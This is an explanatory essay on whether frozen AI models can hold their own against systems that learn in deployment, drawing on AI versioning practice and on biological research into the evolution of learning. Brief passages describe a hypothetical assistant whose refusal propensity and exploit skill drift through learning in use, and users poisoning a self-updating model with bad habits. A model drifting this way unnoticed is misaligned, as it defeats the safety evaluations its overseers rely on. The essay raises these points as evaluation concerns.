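# Must competitive AI systems keep learning, or can frozen systems persist alongside adaptive ones?

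## What does it mean for an AI system to be frozen, or to keep learning?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In most products training then stops, so the model someone uses in June has the same weights as it had in March. A system is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use.

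Animals, people and firms, unlike frozen systems, adjust to what happens to them, and their rivals adjust in turn. So it is natural to suspect that a frozen system must eventually lose to one that keeps learning. Biologists, game theorists and economists have studied versions of this idea for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### From training to use

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) divides the usual life of a model into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, which start as random numbers, until its outputs become useful. Developers adjust the weights further so that the model behaves acceptably, then freeze them. Evaluators test the same fixed model that users get, which is why a test done before release is still informative months later. Telling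 the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*. The developer may collect that praise and use it to train a successor, which is a separate model.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools), attributes freezing to the cost and complexity of constant updates. Another reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which the changes to a network's weights when it learns something new tend to overwrite what it learned before. And if a model updated itself on every user's feedback, anyone who wanted to teach it bad habits could easily do so, a danger that Transformer also raises.

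Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, still release their models as fixed versions in late 2026. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name stands for one set of weights, and an improved version gets a new name. OpenAI offers snapshots, which customers can use to lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. It also offers a moving label, "chat-latest". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has the company pointing that label at a new snapshot in May, June, August and October. A customer who relies on the label gets a system that changes every month or two, although each snapshot behind it is a fixed version. (Some narrower products do run on models that their developers retrain from live use every few hours.)

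A model's behaviour can still change when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that the systems around a model can change, including the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety, and the logic that picks each word from the model's output. These changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, which improved their handling of images without changing the models' names. It advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again.

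### Four levels of change

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a distribution over possible outputs that depends on the weights $\theta$ and on the context $c$, the text the model is given at that moment. Experience can therefore change a given model's behaviour through $\theta$ or through $c$. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, further divide context into text that is lost when a session ends and text that an external store carries over to the next one. They leave out new releases because a release is a deliberate act by a developer and they want to study systems that change on their own. Leaving releases out would be a mistake when the question is about competition, because a customer choosing between two products has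 little reason to care whether the better one improved by itself or was replaced.

That gives four levels at which change can happen:

- Weights during use. Learning in deployment, often called continual learning, means updating a model's weights from its use while it is serving users.
- External memory. This covers the notes, files, retrieved documents and instructions that a fixed model reads and writes but that lie outside its weights.
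- Releases. In a release cycle a developer replaces one fixed model with a newly trained one, with no learning in between.
- The mix of systems on the market. Users move from one system to another, so the population of systems in use can change even when no system in it does.

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes lastingly in response to its own experience in use. A system can therefore be both frozen and adaptive, for example if its model is fixed but it keeps notes on its mistakes and reads them the next day. Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" more strictly, for a system with no adaptation of any kind. Switching between these two meanings causes a good deal of confusion about whether today's models "learn".

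Mirtaheri and colleagues measured learning in the weights separately from learning in the context. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, handling files through an app's interface, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one database. They scored each task before the model could adapt to it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no adaptation, 49.4% with records of its past attempts in the context and its weights unchanged, and 51.6% with weight updates as well. A frozen model could therefore get most of the improvement. The streams were short, between 21 and 44 tasks, and every attempt was graded automatically, so the result does not show what happens over months of messier work.

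Some systems are hard to classify as frozen or learning. Some methods train a small separate network to decide which memories to give the main model. *ENGRAM* (2026), which sorts agent methods by whether they change weights or memory, does not count this as updating the model, though part of the system is plainly learning. Other methods, including the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used, leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra weights. Since the extra weights also determine how the model responds, a system that trains them during use is not frozen.

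### One assistant, four levels

A single product can be frozen at one level and keep learning at another, as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot shows. It offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When a programmer corrects Copilot, the weights of Fable 5.2 do not change.

Copilot's memory does change. According to GitHub, the memory feature, still in public preview, stores facts about a code repository with citations to the lines that support them. Copilot checks those lines against the current code before using a fact, and deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. The parts of the product share what they store. In an example from GitHub's account of building the system (2026), the code review agent learns a project's logging format, and another agent later uses that format to find the right log file for a programmer hunting a bug. Memory of this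 sort makes up for a limitation of weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, observes that a single set of weights serves millions of people and has no way to tell them apart.

GitHub also changes which models are available in Copilot. On 19 October 2026 it retired six models from most of Copilot and suggested a replacement for each, such as GPT-6.1 Sol for GPT-5.5. On 9 November it added Fable 5.2, which had solved more tasks than Fable 5.1 in fewer steps in early testing. On the free and student plans, Copilot itself picks a model for each task from several families, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026), so the models compete to be selected by software.

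A programmer who stopped using Copilot in September and returned in December could find that it had more information about the project and solved harder problems, even though none of its models had learned from use.

### Skills and goals

"Frozen" can describe a system's weights, its overall behaviour or its goals. Copilot's weights stay fixed during use, but its behaviour changes. A system's goals, the outcomes it steers towards, are distinct from both its weights and its behaviour.

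Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns in deployment. Suppose CodeBot talks to many security researchers and comes to understand better how to exploit software flaws. Its capabilities have grown, but its willingness to help attackers may not have changed. Now suppose users keep objecting when CodeBot refuses their requests, most of them turn out to have honest reasons, and CodeBot starts to refuse less often. Its propensity to refuse has changed, even though it has learned no new technique.

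A system's skills and goals can also change together unintentionally, because the same weights hold both and the part that makes a model safe is not isolated from the rest. Training on one trait can even shift another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. An observer can measure a propensity but must infer a goal from many propensities, so it is harder to establish that a system's goals have stayed the same than that its weights have. Whether fixed goals help or hurt a system in the long run is a different question from whether fixed skills do.

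### Borrowed terms

Much of the theory comes from evolutionary biology, and five of its terms recur.

Fitness is expected reproductive success. In a wood where a moth's colouring hides it from birds, it tends to leave more offspring than a conspicuous moth, so it has higher fitness there. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is the rate at which people keep using, copy or fund a system.

Plasticity is an organism's ability to develop a different body or behave differently in different conditions. Learning is one form of plasticity, but some water fleas grow defensive spines without any learning when the water carries chemical traces of a predator. Canalization, by contrast, is the evolved tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbances. Wild fruit flies, for example, nearly always grow four large bristles on one plate of the back, across a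 wide range of temperatures and genetic backgrounds.

Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage, rather than an individual, to produce variation on which selection can act usefully. In Darwin's finches, partly separate developmental pathways control the depth and length of the beak, so selection can change one without changing the other. Bet-hedging means accepting lower average success in return for less variation in success over time. In many desert plants, for example, some seeds stay dormant each year, which reduces the number of offspring in a wet year but allows the line to survive a drought.

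The translation into AI runs roughly as follows.

| Biology | AI | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning in deployment | External memory can do much of the same work with fixed weights |
| Generations | Releases | A developer can run an old release beside its successors for as long as it likes |
| Species | Product lines | Developers can copy methods from rival lines |

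The analogy fails in three respects. First, AI systems can be copied exactly, whereas offspring differ from their parents. Copies of a model with the same weights and no memory give the same distribution of answers to the same input. A million copies therefore count as one type, with one set of weaknesses, which matters for any argument that relies on variety within a population.

What one copy learns can also pass to all the others. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) note in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* that biological evolution has apparently produced no mechanism for offspring to inherit a parent's learned behaviour. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits acquired in life, which is mostly wrong for animals but true of software. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of frozen models with an external memory, the stored lessons remained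 useful when another model used them. Each animal has to learn for itself, whereas a developer can train a system once and share the benefit with every copy. Biological estimates of the resources learning requires will therefore tend to be too high for AI, though bad lessons spread just as easily as good ones.

Finally, developers change AI systems on purpose, whereas mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. A developer can see a weakness, train against it, test the result and withdraw it if it fails. Biological results that depend on blind variation therefore carry over poorly to AI. Results that depend on how fast the environment changes, or on how much harm a wrong guess does, carry over better because they hold wherever the variation came from.

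### Surviving, holding a share, staying on top

Persisting alongside adaptive systems could mean merely surviving, keeping a stable share of use, or remaining the leading system. Whether a frozen system can do each is a separate question, and the answers may differ.

A system persists if it remains in use, even at a small share. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and newer models in the same line have since overtaken it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists it as "legacy" but still active, with retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027. Copilot will drop it on 14 December 2026 and recommends Fable 5.2 instead, according to KIberblick's *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (2026). A model can therefore remain available on one platform after another has dropped it. Whether it remains can also have little to do with its merit. Copilot will remove Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same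 day, except for individual subscribers on annual plans.

To hold a stable share, a frozen system also needs something to push its share back up when it falls, such as being cheaper to run or having rivals that crowd each other out. It stays on top only if no rival, learning or frozen, does better on the measures that matter.

Each of the three questions can also be asked about a single model or about a line of models. Fable 5's removal from Copilot is good evidence that individual models age quickly. But its replacement is also frozen, so the removal doesn't show that learning in deployment beats a steady run of fixed releases.

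## When is learning worth its cost?

Biologists usually explain learning as a way for animals to adjust to changing surroundings, though what an animal learned yesterday is only useful if today is similar. In 1991 David Stephens, who studies animal behaviour, argued that change alone is not enough to favour learning. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises the conclusion that learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

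An insect may have to choose between two kinds of fruit on which to lay its eggs. If the same fruit has been better for thousands of generations, an inherited preference works from the first day. If the better fruit changes every hour, what the insect learns in the morning will mislead it in the afternoon. Learning is worthwhile between these extremes, when the better fruit differs from one generation to the next but stays the same throughout an insect's life. The insect then makes a few mistakes early on but chooses well for the rest of its life.

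Learning also requires experience that contains the relevant information. In *Origins of Knowledge*, Versace and Vallortigara (2015) report that fruit flies with no previous experience prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, which helps protect the offspring from parasitic wasps. A fly rarely meets its offspring, so it would have little chance of learning this, whether or not the risk from wasps is stable. Versace and Vallortigara also point out that inborn knowledge of this kind occurs in short-lived species, for which trial and error could do more harm than good.

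### A worked example

Suppose an animal chooses between two options in every round of its life, and its surroundings make the same option right every time. A fixed type always makes the same choice. It earns 1 per round if that choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its choice is right in a share $p$ of lifetimes, it earns $p$ per round on average.

A learner guesses for the first $k$ of its $T$ rounds and is right half the time. After that it is right with probability $r$. It also pays $c$ in every round for the ability to learn, for example because a larger brain needs more food. Its average is

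$$\frac{k/2 + (T-k)\,r}{T} - c.$$

With $T=100$, $k=10$, $r=0.95$ and $c=0.05$, the learner averages 0.855, so a fixed type does better only if it matches its surroundings in more than 85.5% of lifetimes. If life lasts only 20 rounds, the learner spends half of it guessing and its average falls to 0.675, so a fixed type that matches in 70% of lifetimes does better.

Rearranging the formula shows where the threshold $p^*$ comes from:

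$$p^* = r - c - \frac{k}{T}\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The last term is what the learner loses by starting out ignorant, and it shrinks as life gets longer. However long the learner lives, it earns less than $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ per round, because it still makes occasional mistakes and has to feed its brain. A fixed type that is right 95% of the time therefore beats it at any length of life. A fixed type with a randomly chosen preference is right half the time, and the learner must live at least 12 rounds to beat it.

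So far the right option has stayed the same for life. Suppose instead that it switches every 20 rounds and that the learner takes 10 rounds to catch up. During those 10 rounds the learner acts on what it learned before the switch, so it is right only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its average is $(10 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.95)/20 - 0.05 = 0.45$, while a fixed type would get 0.5 by sticking to either option. If the option switches every 100 rounds, the learner averages 0.81 and is again well ahead of the fixed type.

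All these figures are averages over individuals whose luck differs. They do not cover bad years that hit a whole population at once, which affect long-run growth differently.

The speed of learning therefore matters only in relation to how long conditions last. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, modelled this with foragers that live on two foods whose abundance changes with the seasons. Each forager is born with an aptitude $a$ for one food and $1-a$ for the other, and learning can raise its skill at either by up to $\delta$. The shorter the season, or the slower the learning, the smaller $\delta$ is. If both foods are equally common over time, a forager's fitness before the cost of learning is

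$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(1,\,a+\delta)^q + \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1,\,1-a+\delta)^q,$$

where a value of $q$ above 1 means that a specialist does better than a forager with middling skill at both.

With $q=2$, a specialist that cannot learn earns 0.5. A forager that learns fast enough to master either food within the season ($\delta=0.5$) earns 1 if it is born with no leaning towards either food. A slower learner ($\delta=0.2$) can earn at most 0.58. Slow learning therefore adds at most 0.08, compared with 0.5 for fast learning, and even a moderate cost could cancel the smaller gain.

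### Flies that evolved to learn

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) say in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that ideas like these are hard to test on living species. Comparing species requires assuming things about their evolutionary past that often can't be known, and "change" means different things in different models. Experiments on fruit flies can avoid the first problem. The flies can go through a generation in two weeks, so an experimenter can control how their environment changes and observe what evolves.

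Dunlap and Stephens (2009) took this approach in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, noting that the field had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". In an experiment that ran for 30 generations, they varied how fixed the best action was, which corresponds roughly to $p$ in the example, and how reliable the flies' experience was, which corresponds to $r$. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a dissertation that covers the same work, reports that the two factors interacted to determine whether learning or non-learning evolved.

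This fits the threshold. Reliable experience helps a fly little if its inherited preference is nearly always right, and a changeable world does not favour learning if experience is a poor guide to it. A second experiment, over 40 generations, varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. Flies evolved to learn better about smells than about colours where smells had been reliable, and better about colours than about smells where colours had been reliable.

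Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki studied the cost of learning. They bred better learners from wild flies caught in Basel, using eight experimental populations and eight controls. In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly (Mery, 2003, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila Melanogaster*). For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. For the next six hours, neither did.

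The experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs that the flies laid in the last three hours, on the fruit that had been free of quinine at the start. A fly that remembered which fruit had been bitter therefore left more offspring. The bitter fruit alternated from one generation to the next, so an inherited preference for one fruit did not help. The control flies never encountered quinine.

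From about generation 15, the experimental flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. One 45-minute exposure changed their choice, while the controls needed three or five, depending on the fruit. The experimental flies still showed the effect three hours after training, but the controls lost it within two. With enough training the controls did just as well, so the experimental flies learned faster and remembered longer, but their best performance was no better. Mery estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions.

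The better learners competed less well for food as larvae. Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each population into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain, and so little food that fewer than half of the larvae could survive. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while the better learners made up only about 55% in theirs. Inbreeding could have produced a similar weakness, but the difference remained when the experimenters crossed separate populations within each group.

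The larvae hadn't learned anything about where to lay eggs. Their disadvantage came from having a capacity that they would use only as adults, if at all. Mery also found a disadvantage to using the ability. The worked example includes both in $c$, but a competitor that switches learning off avoids only the second.

The trade-off also works in reverse. Flies that Kawecki's laboratory bred to cope with very poor food were worse learners. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for long life had almost 40% less learning ability when young. Conversely, females from the better-learning populations died about 15% earlier than controls, and males 10% earlier. Kawecki notes that the shorter life may not matter much in the wild, because few flies there live long enough to grow old. The larvae's weakness is probably more important.

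The drawbacks of learning depend on the conditions. In benign conditions, Kawecki's team found no difference between the better learners and the controls in survival to adulthood, speed of development, body size or early egg-laying. They also found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites that attack the larvae. A learner can therefore seem to have no extra drawbacks until resources run short. The 15% gain and the loss in crowded vials come from different conditions, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net value of learning to a wild fly.

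Mery found that learning ability also evolved in an environment that stayed constant. This seems to contradict Stephens, but a constant environment favours a fixed preference only once that preference is right. The flies' average inborn preference for orange started at only about 57% where orange was always the better choice, and their preference for pineapple started at 40% where pineapple was always better. Learning could make up the difference while the inborn preference evolved. Similarly, stable tasks favour a frozen AI model only if its training has already prepared it for them. Otherwise, a learning rival has plenty of time to overtake it.

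### Learning outside the laboratory

Few experiments have shown that learning improves fitness in nature. Kawecki lists some exceptions, including a study that correlated bumblebees' speed of learning with their success at foraging in the wild. The correlation doesn't show whether fast learning improves foraging or healthy bees are simply better at both. Bumblebees also face the penalty for ignorance, $k$ in the example, because they need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently.

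Skill in a laboratory test does not always carry over to the field. Honeybees in the laboratory remember flowers they associate with danger, but in the field they apparently fail to learn to avoid flowers where predatory crab spiders wait. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, cite this case as a reason for caution about the laboratory experiments on flies, in which the animals are kept in a small space with strong smells they cannot escape.

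Zrelec and colleagues therefore released flies in a large greenhouse full of plants. Beforehand, some flies had tasted apple jelly that was good and orange jelly that was bitter, and others the opposite. The researchers then set out traps smelling of the two fruits. The flies were more likely to turn up in traps with the smell they had learned to like, even after a night in the greenhouse with neither smell present. In another version, the flies learned while flying freely. So flies use learning in something like natural conditions, though the researchers did not measure whether those that learned left more offspring.

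The fact that nearly all animals can learn does not show that learning is a net benefit to every species. Zrelec and colleagues point out that some learning may persist as a by-product of the flexibility a nervous system needs in order to develop, so selection may not have removed it even where its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Learners and non-learners in direct competition

The fly experiments either tested learners and non-learners against a common rival or compared the two groups' averages. Thomsen and Rasmussen instead put learners and non-learners in the same simulated population. Each organism is a string of ten bits, and so is its environment. The more of its bits match the environment's, the faster the organism gathers resources. Once it has enough, it divides, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population.

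The organisms come in three types. Non-learners keep the same string for life and pass it on with occasional copying errors. Plain learners occasionally flip one of their own bits at random and undo the flip if their income falls. Each attempt uses resources. Their offspring start from the string the parent was born with. Lamarckian learners do the same, except that their offspring inherit the parent's improved string.

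When the surroundings stayed constant, a population of Lamarckian learners improved fastest and then stopped learning. The tendency to attempt learning, which Thomsen and Rasmussen call curiosity, can change and pass to offspring. Curious organisms did well while much remained to discover, but once most bits in their strings were correct, nearly every attempt made things worse and wasted resources. By about step 500, every organism had a perfect string and no curiosity. This happened less readily with 30-bit strings, because more remained to discover.

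The cost of each attempt had to be very high before it made learning the slower method. An organism normally needed 10 units of resources to divide and spent 0.1 on each attempt to learn. In separate populations, non-learners improved faster than Lamarckian learners only when an attempt cost 9 units, almost as much as the threshold for a new copy. (They also did so when Thomsen and Rasmussen capped curiosity at a very low level, since learners who hardly ever try have little advantage.)

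The resources needed to reproduce made more difference. Thomsen and Rasmussen reasoned that learning needs extra machinery and that passing on what was learned needs still more, so they multiplied the resources needed for reproduction by the same factor at each step. At a factor of 2, a plain learner needs twice the resources of a non-learner to reproduce, and a Lamarckian learner, which passes on what it learned, needs four times as much. With 100 organisms of each type in a constant environment, Lamarckian learners won most contests at factors below 1.8. Above that, plain learners often won as long as learning attempts used few resources, and non-learners won when learning and reproduction both used many.

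Thomsen and Rasmussen then tested changing surroundings. They first kept the types apart, set the same copying cost for all, and scrambled the surroundings every 100 steps. Over 20 runs, Lamarckian learners matched their surroundings on 67% of bits on average, plain learners on 60% and non-learners on 52%. A random string would match on 50%, so the non-learners had barely adapted. This result fits the usual argument for learning, because the surroundings changed too quickly for selection to keep up but slowly enough for individuals to adapt.

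In direct competition, Lamarckian learners still dominated when copying costs were equal. But when their copying cost was at least 1.2 times that of the others, non-learners and plain learners took over wherever environmental changes were both large and frequent. Which of these two won depended mainly on the cost of learning. When learning and copying costs were both high, non-learners dominated the changing environments, while Lamarckian learners still often won in constant or nearly constant ones. Thomsen and Rasmussen had instead expected learners to be strongest where change was fastest.

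They only partly explain the reversal, but their figures suggest much of the reason. In the separate populations, Lamarckian learners matched their surroundings about 30% better than non-learners, and plain learners about 16% better. Resources come in proportion to matching bits, so learners also gained about 30% and 16% more resources, before subtracting what learning uses. At a multiple of 1.2, a plain learner needs 20% more resources for each copy and a Lamarckian learner 44% more, which exceeds the extra resources each gains. The comparison is rough because the two sets of simulations used different settings, but it shows how a modest multiple can cancel a large advantage in skill.

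The size of each change matters too, because a learner alters only one bit at a time. If a single bit in the surroundings changes, a well-matched learner loses a tenth of its income until it corrects the mismatch. A complete change leaves about five of its ten bits wrong. The learner then needs about 46 attempts on average to put all five right, because its random flips can also land on the ten further bits that set its curiosity. If the surroundings change completely again before then, much of that effort is wasted, and a string inherited from a Lamarckian parent is no better than a random one. Non-learners are also badly matched, but they need few resources to copy themselves, and those that happen to match multiply fastest.

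Thomsen and Rasmussen stress that their learning rule is crude and that another would give different results. An organism that could recognise a familiar pattern and change many bits at once would cope much better with sudden change, so the multiple of 1.2 has no special meaning outside the simulation. They also ran too few contests to locate the boundaries between winners precisely. Chance eventually eliminates all but one type from any small population like theirs, so the results indicate which type takes over, but not whether a losing type could have kept a small share in a larger population.

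Copying a system's weights costs about the same whether or not the system will keep learning. For AI systems, the closest equivalent to the extra cost of learning is the cost of repeated testing, which a frozen model largely avoids.

Sharing experience, by contrast, favors learning. Suppose a thousand copies of the learner in the worked example pool their experience and so finish 10 rounds' worth of guessing in one round. In a life of 20 rounds, a fixed type must then be right in almost 88% of lifetimes to win, up from 67.5%. The ceiling stays at 90% unless pooling also makes learning more accurate or reduces the resources it uses.

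## Does selection favour stability or the capacity to change?

The descendants of a type that cannot learn may still behave differently from it. Offspring can start with settings that their parents lacked, and a skill that one generation has to learn can be inborn in a later one. A lineage can therefore keep up with its surroundings even if none of its members learns, provided it produces enough useful variation. Stable development can store such variation as well as reduce it.

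### Hidden variation

In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington proposed canalization to explain why wild animals of one species turn out so alike despite differences in their genes and surroundings. A strong enough shock can overwhelm this stability. When Waddington heated fly pupae, some grew into adults with a gap in the veins of their wings. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring, selected the ones with the gap, and repeated this for many generations. Eventually some flies developed the gap without any heat, which Waddington called genetic assimilation.

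Ordinary selection can explain the result, even though it looks like Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits. Some flies carry gene variants that favour the gap but have no visible effect during normal development. Heat exposes the effect, so the breeder can select for it. After enough generations, the variants are so common, and occur together so often, that they produce the gap without heat.

Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, tested this explanation with a different trait, extra wing veins. They heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours and bred from the adults with extra veins. In a population made by crossing four inbred lines, the trait appeared without heat from the eighth generation onwards. Of the four inbred lines themselves, only one developed the trait without heat, one never did, and two died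 out under the repeated shocks. The line that developed it had started with almost four times as much genetic variation as the one that never did.

The variants responsible were already present in the original flies, and the researchers found no evidence that heat had created them. Selection required genetic variation but not heat. When Sabarís and colleagues selected for extra veins at normal temperatures, the trait spread in those flies too, partly through different genes.

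The best-known candidate for what keeps such variation hidden is Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold into their working shape. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist showed that flies with too little working Hsp90 developed a wide range of deformities that depended on their genetic background. According to *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance*, after several generations of selection for a deformity, nearly all the flies had it, even when Hsp90 function was fully restored. Stress damages many proteins at once and can use up the available Hsp90, so the effects of hidden variants might appear just when a population needs new traits.

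Most of the traits that appear this way in animals are harmful, which counts against the idea. But *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (Sayed, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) reports a useful one in flour beetles. Blocking Hsp90 for one generation brought out a small-eyed form that its descendants kept, and the researchers traced it to a single gene. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs had 24.3 offspring on average and normal-eyed pairs had 18.3, but the two did about equally well under a normal cycle of day and night.

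Hsp90 does store hidden variation, but this may be a by-product of selection rather than something Hsp90 evolved to do. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) describes a test with yeast strains that had collected new mutations under almost no selection. When the experimenters impaired Hsp90, those strains became more alike, while strains from the wild became more different. So Hsp90 more often lets a new mutation take effect than hides it. In the wild, selection removes many of the mutations whose effects show, so hidden mutations are overrepresented among those that remain.

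### Learning first, instinct later

Learning can also give a lineage time to evolve. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that animals that learn a useful behaviour keep their lineage alive long enough for evolution to make the behaviour inborn. Their offspring inherit only the ability to learn the behaviour, so Baldwin's idea does not depend on Lamarck's view that acquired traits are inherited.

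Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this idea in 1987. Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 settings, each 0, 1 or open. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of 0s and 1s is useful. An individual with 19 correct settings and one wrong one does no better than one with 20 wrong settings, so selection has nothing to guide it towards the useful combination.

With learning, an individual guesses all its open settings at random in each of up to 1,000 trials, and stops when it has the whole combination right. Its fitness is 1 if it never succeeds and rises towards 20 the sooner it does. If half the settings start open, a quarter right and a quarter wrong, the chance of having no wrong inborn setting is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so roughly three individuals in the first generation can find the answer. An individual with ten open settings needs 1,024 guesses on average, and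 one with nine needs 512. Selection can build up the answer one setting at a time because each correct setting that becomes inborn halves the average number of guesses.

In *The forces at hand*, Le (2026) ran a version of this model with at most 300 guesses per lifetime. The population found the answer within 200 generations in all 12 runs with learning, but in only two of 12 without it. By then, about 91% of the settings in the runs with learning were inborn and correct.

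The remaining 9% stayed open mainly because they did little harm. With 1,000 guesses available, an individual with one open setting needs two guesses on average, while an individual with every setting inborn needs one. The extra guess lowers fitness by only 0.02 out of 20. Chance can easily outweigh a penalty that small, and in longer runs each setting became either inborn or open throughout the population.

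Researchers who took up the simulation mostly emphasised that learning speeds up evolution. Turney argues in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that Baldwin's account also includes a later stage, when selection favours instinct over learning. Learning helps when a behaviour is new, because evolving the complete instinct at once might require too large a genetic change. Once a small genetic change could produce the instinct, learning becomes a disadvantage, because it is better to be born avoiding snakes than to find out about them by trial and error.

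Turney compares instinct to a strong bias in a machine-learning system. If the bias points the right way, a stronger one is better because the system then needs less data. If it points the wrong way, a weak bias is better because less data can correct it. The best balance therefore shifts as a lineage's inborn guesses improve, and it shifts back if the world changes and makes them wrong. (A developer can take a shortcut that evolution lacks, by training what a deployed model has learned straight into its successor.)

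### Why stay flexible?

If instinct replaces learning wherever it can, something must explain why learning persists. Le tested whether social learning could, using a model in which individuals base their guesses on what successful members of the previous generation did. Earlier studies had reported that populations with social learning keep more of their settings open, and interpreted this as a sign that selection favours flexibility.

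Suppose that in each generation the right answer changes at one of the $L$ settings with probability $\psi$. Let $F(q)$ be the average fitness of an individual that has $q$ open settings and all the others correct. Leaving one more setting open then changes its expected fitness by

$$\frac{\psi}{L}\bigl(F(q+1)-1\bigr)-\left(1-\psi\,\frac{L-q}{L}\right)\bigl(F(q)-F(q+1)\bigr).$$

The first term is the benefit, which is the chance that the change hits that setting multiplied by the fitness the individual would have lost if the setting had been inborn. The second term is the penalty for having one more thing to guess. In a world that never changes, $\psi$ is zero, so only the penalty remains. Social learning reduces the penalty by making guesses more accurate, but it cannot create a benefit. The proof holds for this model once selection has removed the wrong inborn settings. Before then, an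 open setting can still be an advantage because the inborn alternative may be wrong.

The best number of settings to leave open depends on how accurately an individual guesses. With 20 settings, 1,000 guesses and a change in one generation out of ten, the benefit of an open setting is about 0.095, enough to offset five extra guesses. For an individual that guesses at random, the third open setting adds four guesses and the fourth adds eight, so it is best to leave three open. If copying others lets the individual guess each setting correctly 90% of the time, even the twentieth open setting adds less than one guess, so it is best to leave all 20 open.

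The simulations matched the formula's predictions. In an unchanging world, selection worked against open settings in all 132 runs. Selection began to favour open settings once the answer changed often enough. That threshold was between 2% and 5% of generations when copied guesses were right 90% of the time, and between 12% and 18% when they were right 82% of the time.

The amount of flexibility left at the end did not reliably show whether selection had favoured it. In one set of runs in an unchanging world, 80% of the settings were open both at the start and 400 generations later, although selection worked against open settings throughout. The penalty was too small to have much effect. A product feature that costs little to keep may persist for the same reason.

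Three quarters of the populations without social learning permanently lost the correct answer when it changed only once in 200 generations on average. But this result depends on an unusual assumption in the model, that settings never mutate. Once every individual has the same inborn value for a setting, the population cannot recover if that value becomes wrong. Real lineages can mutate, so they have another way to keep up.

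### Selection for the future

That second way is evolvability, and it is hard to see how selection could improve it. A mutation that makes a lineage better at adapting later has to survive until then. If it also makes its carriers 1% less fit now, and they start as half the population, their share falls below 1% after 500 generations. With a 5% disadvantage, they have almost certainly died out by then. Even a mutation with no effect on present fitness can disappear by chance. Sexual reproduction also often separates the mutation from the useful changes it helped to produce, so it doesn't spread with them.

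None of this rules out selection for evolvability, as a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* shows. Richard Lenski started it in 1988 with 12 populations from a single ancestor, and they have since passed 73,000 generations. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* reports that half of them became mutators, strains with an unusually high mutation rate. The usual cause is a fault in DNA repair genes, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*.

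Mutators can benefit quickly, because a cell with faulty repair is more likely than its neighbours to gain a useful mutation. When it does, its descendants take over and carry the fault with them, because these bacteria reproduce without sex and pass on their genes as a block. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes how mutators in long infections later accumulate damage until they compete poorly and struggle to colonise new places. Giraud and colleagues found the same pattern in the guts of mice in 2001. A high mutation rate helped *E. coli* adapt to the gut at first, but the extra mutations were often harmful in other environments.

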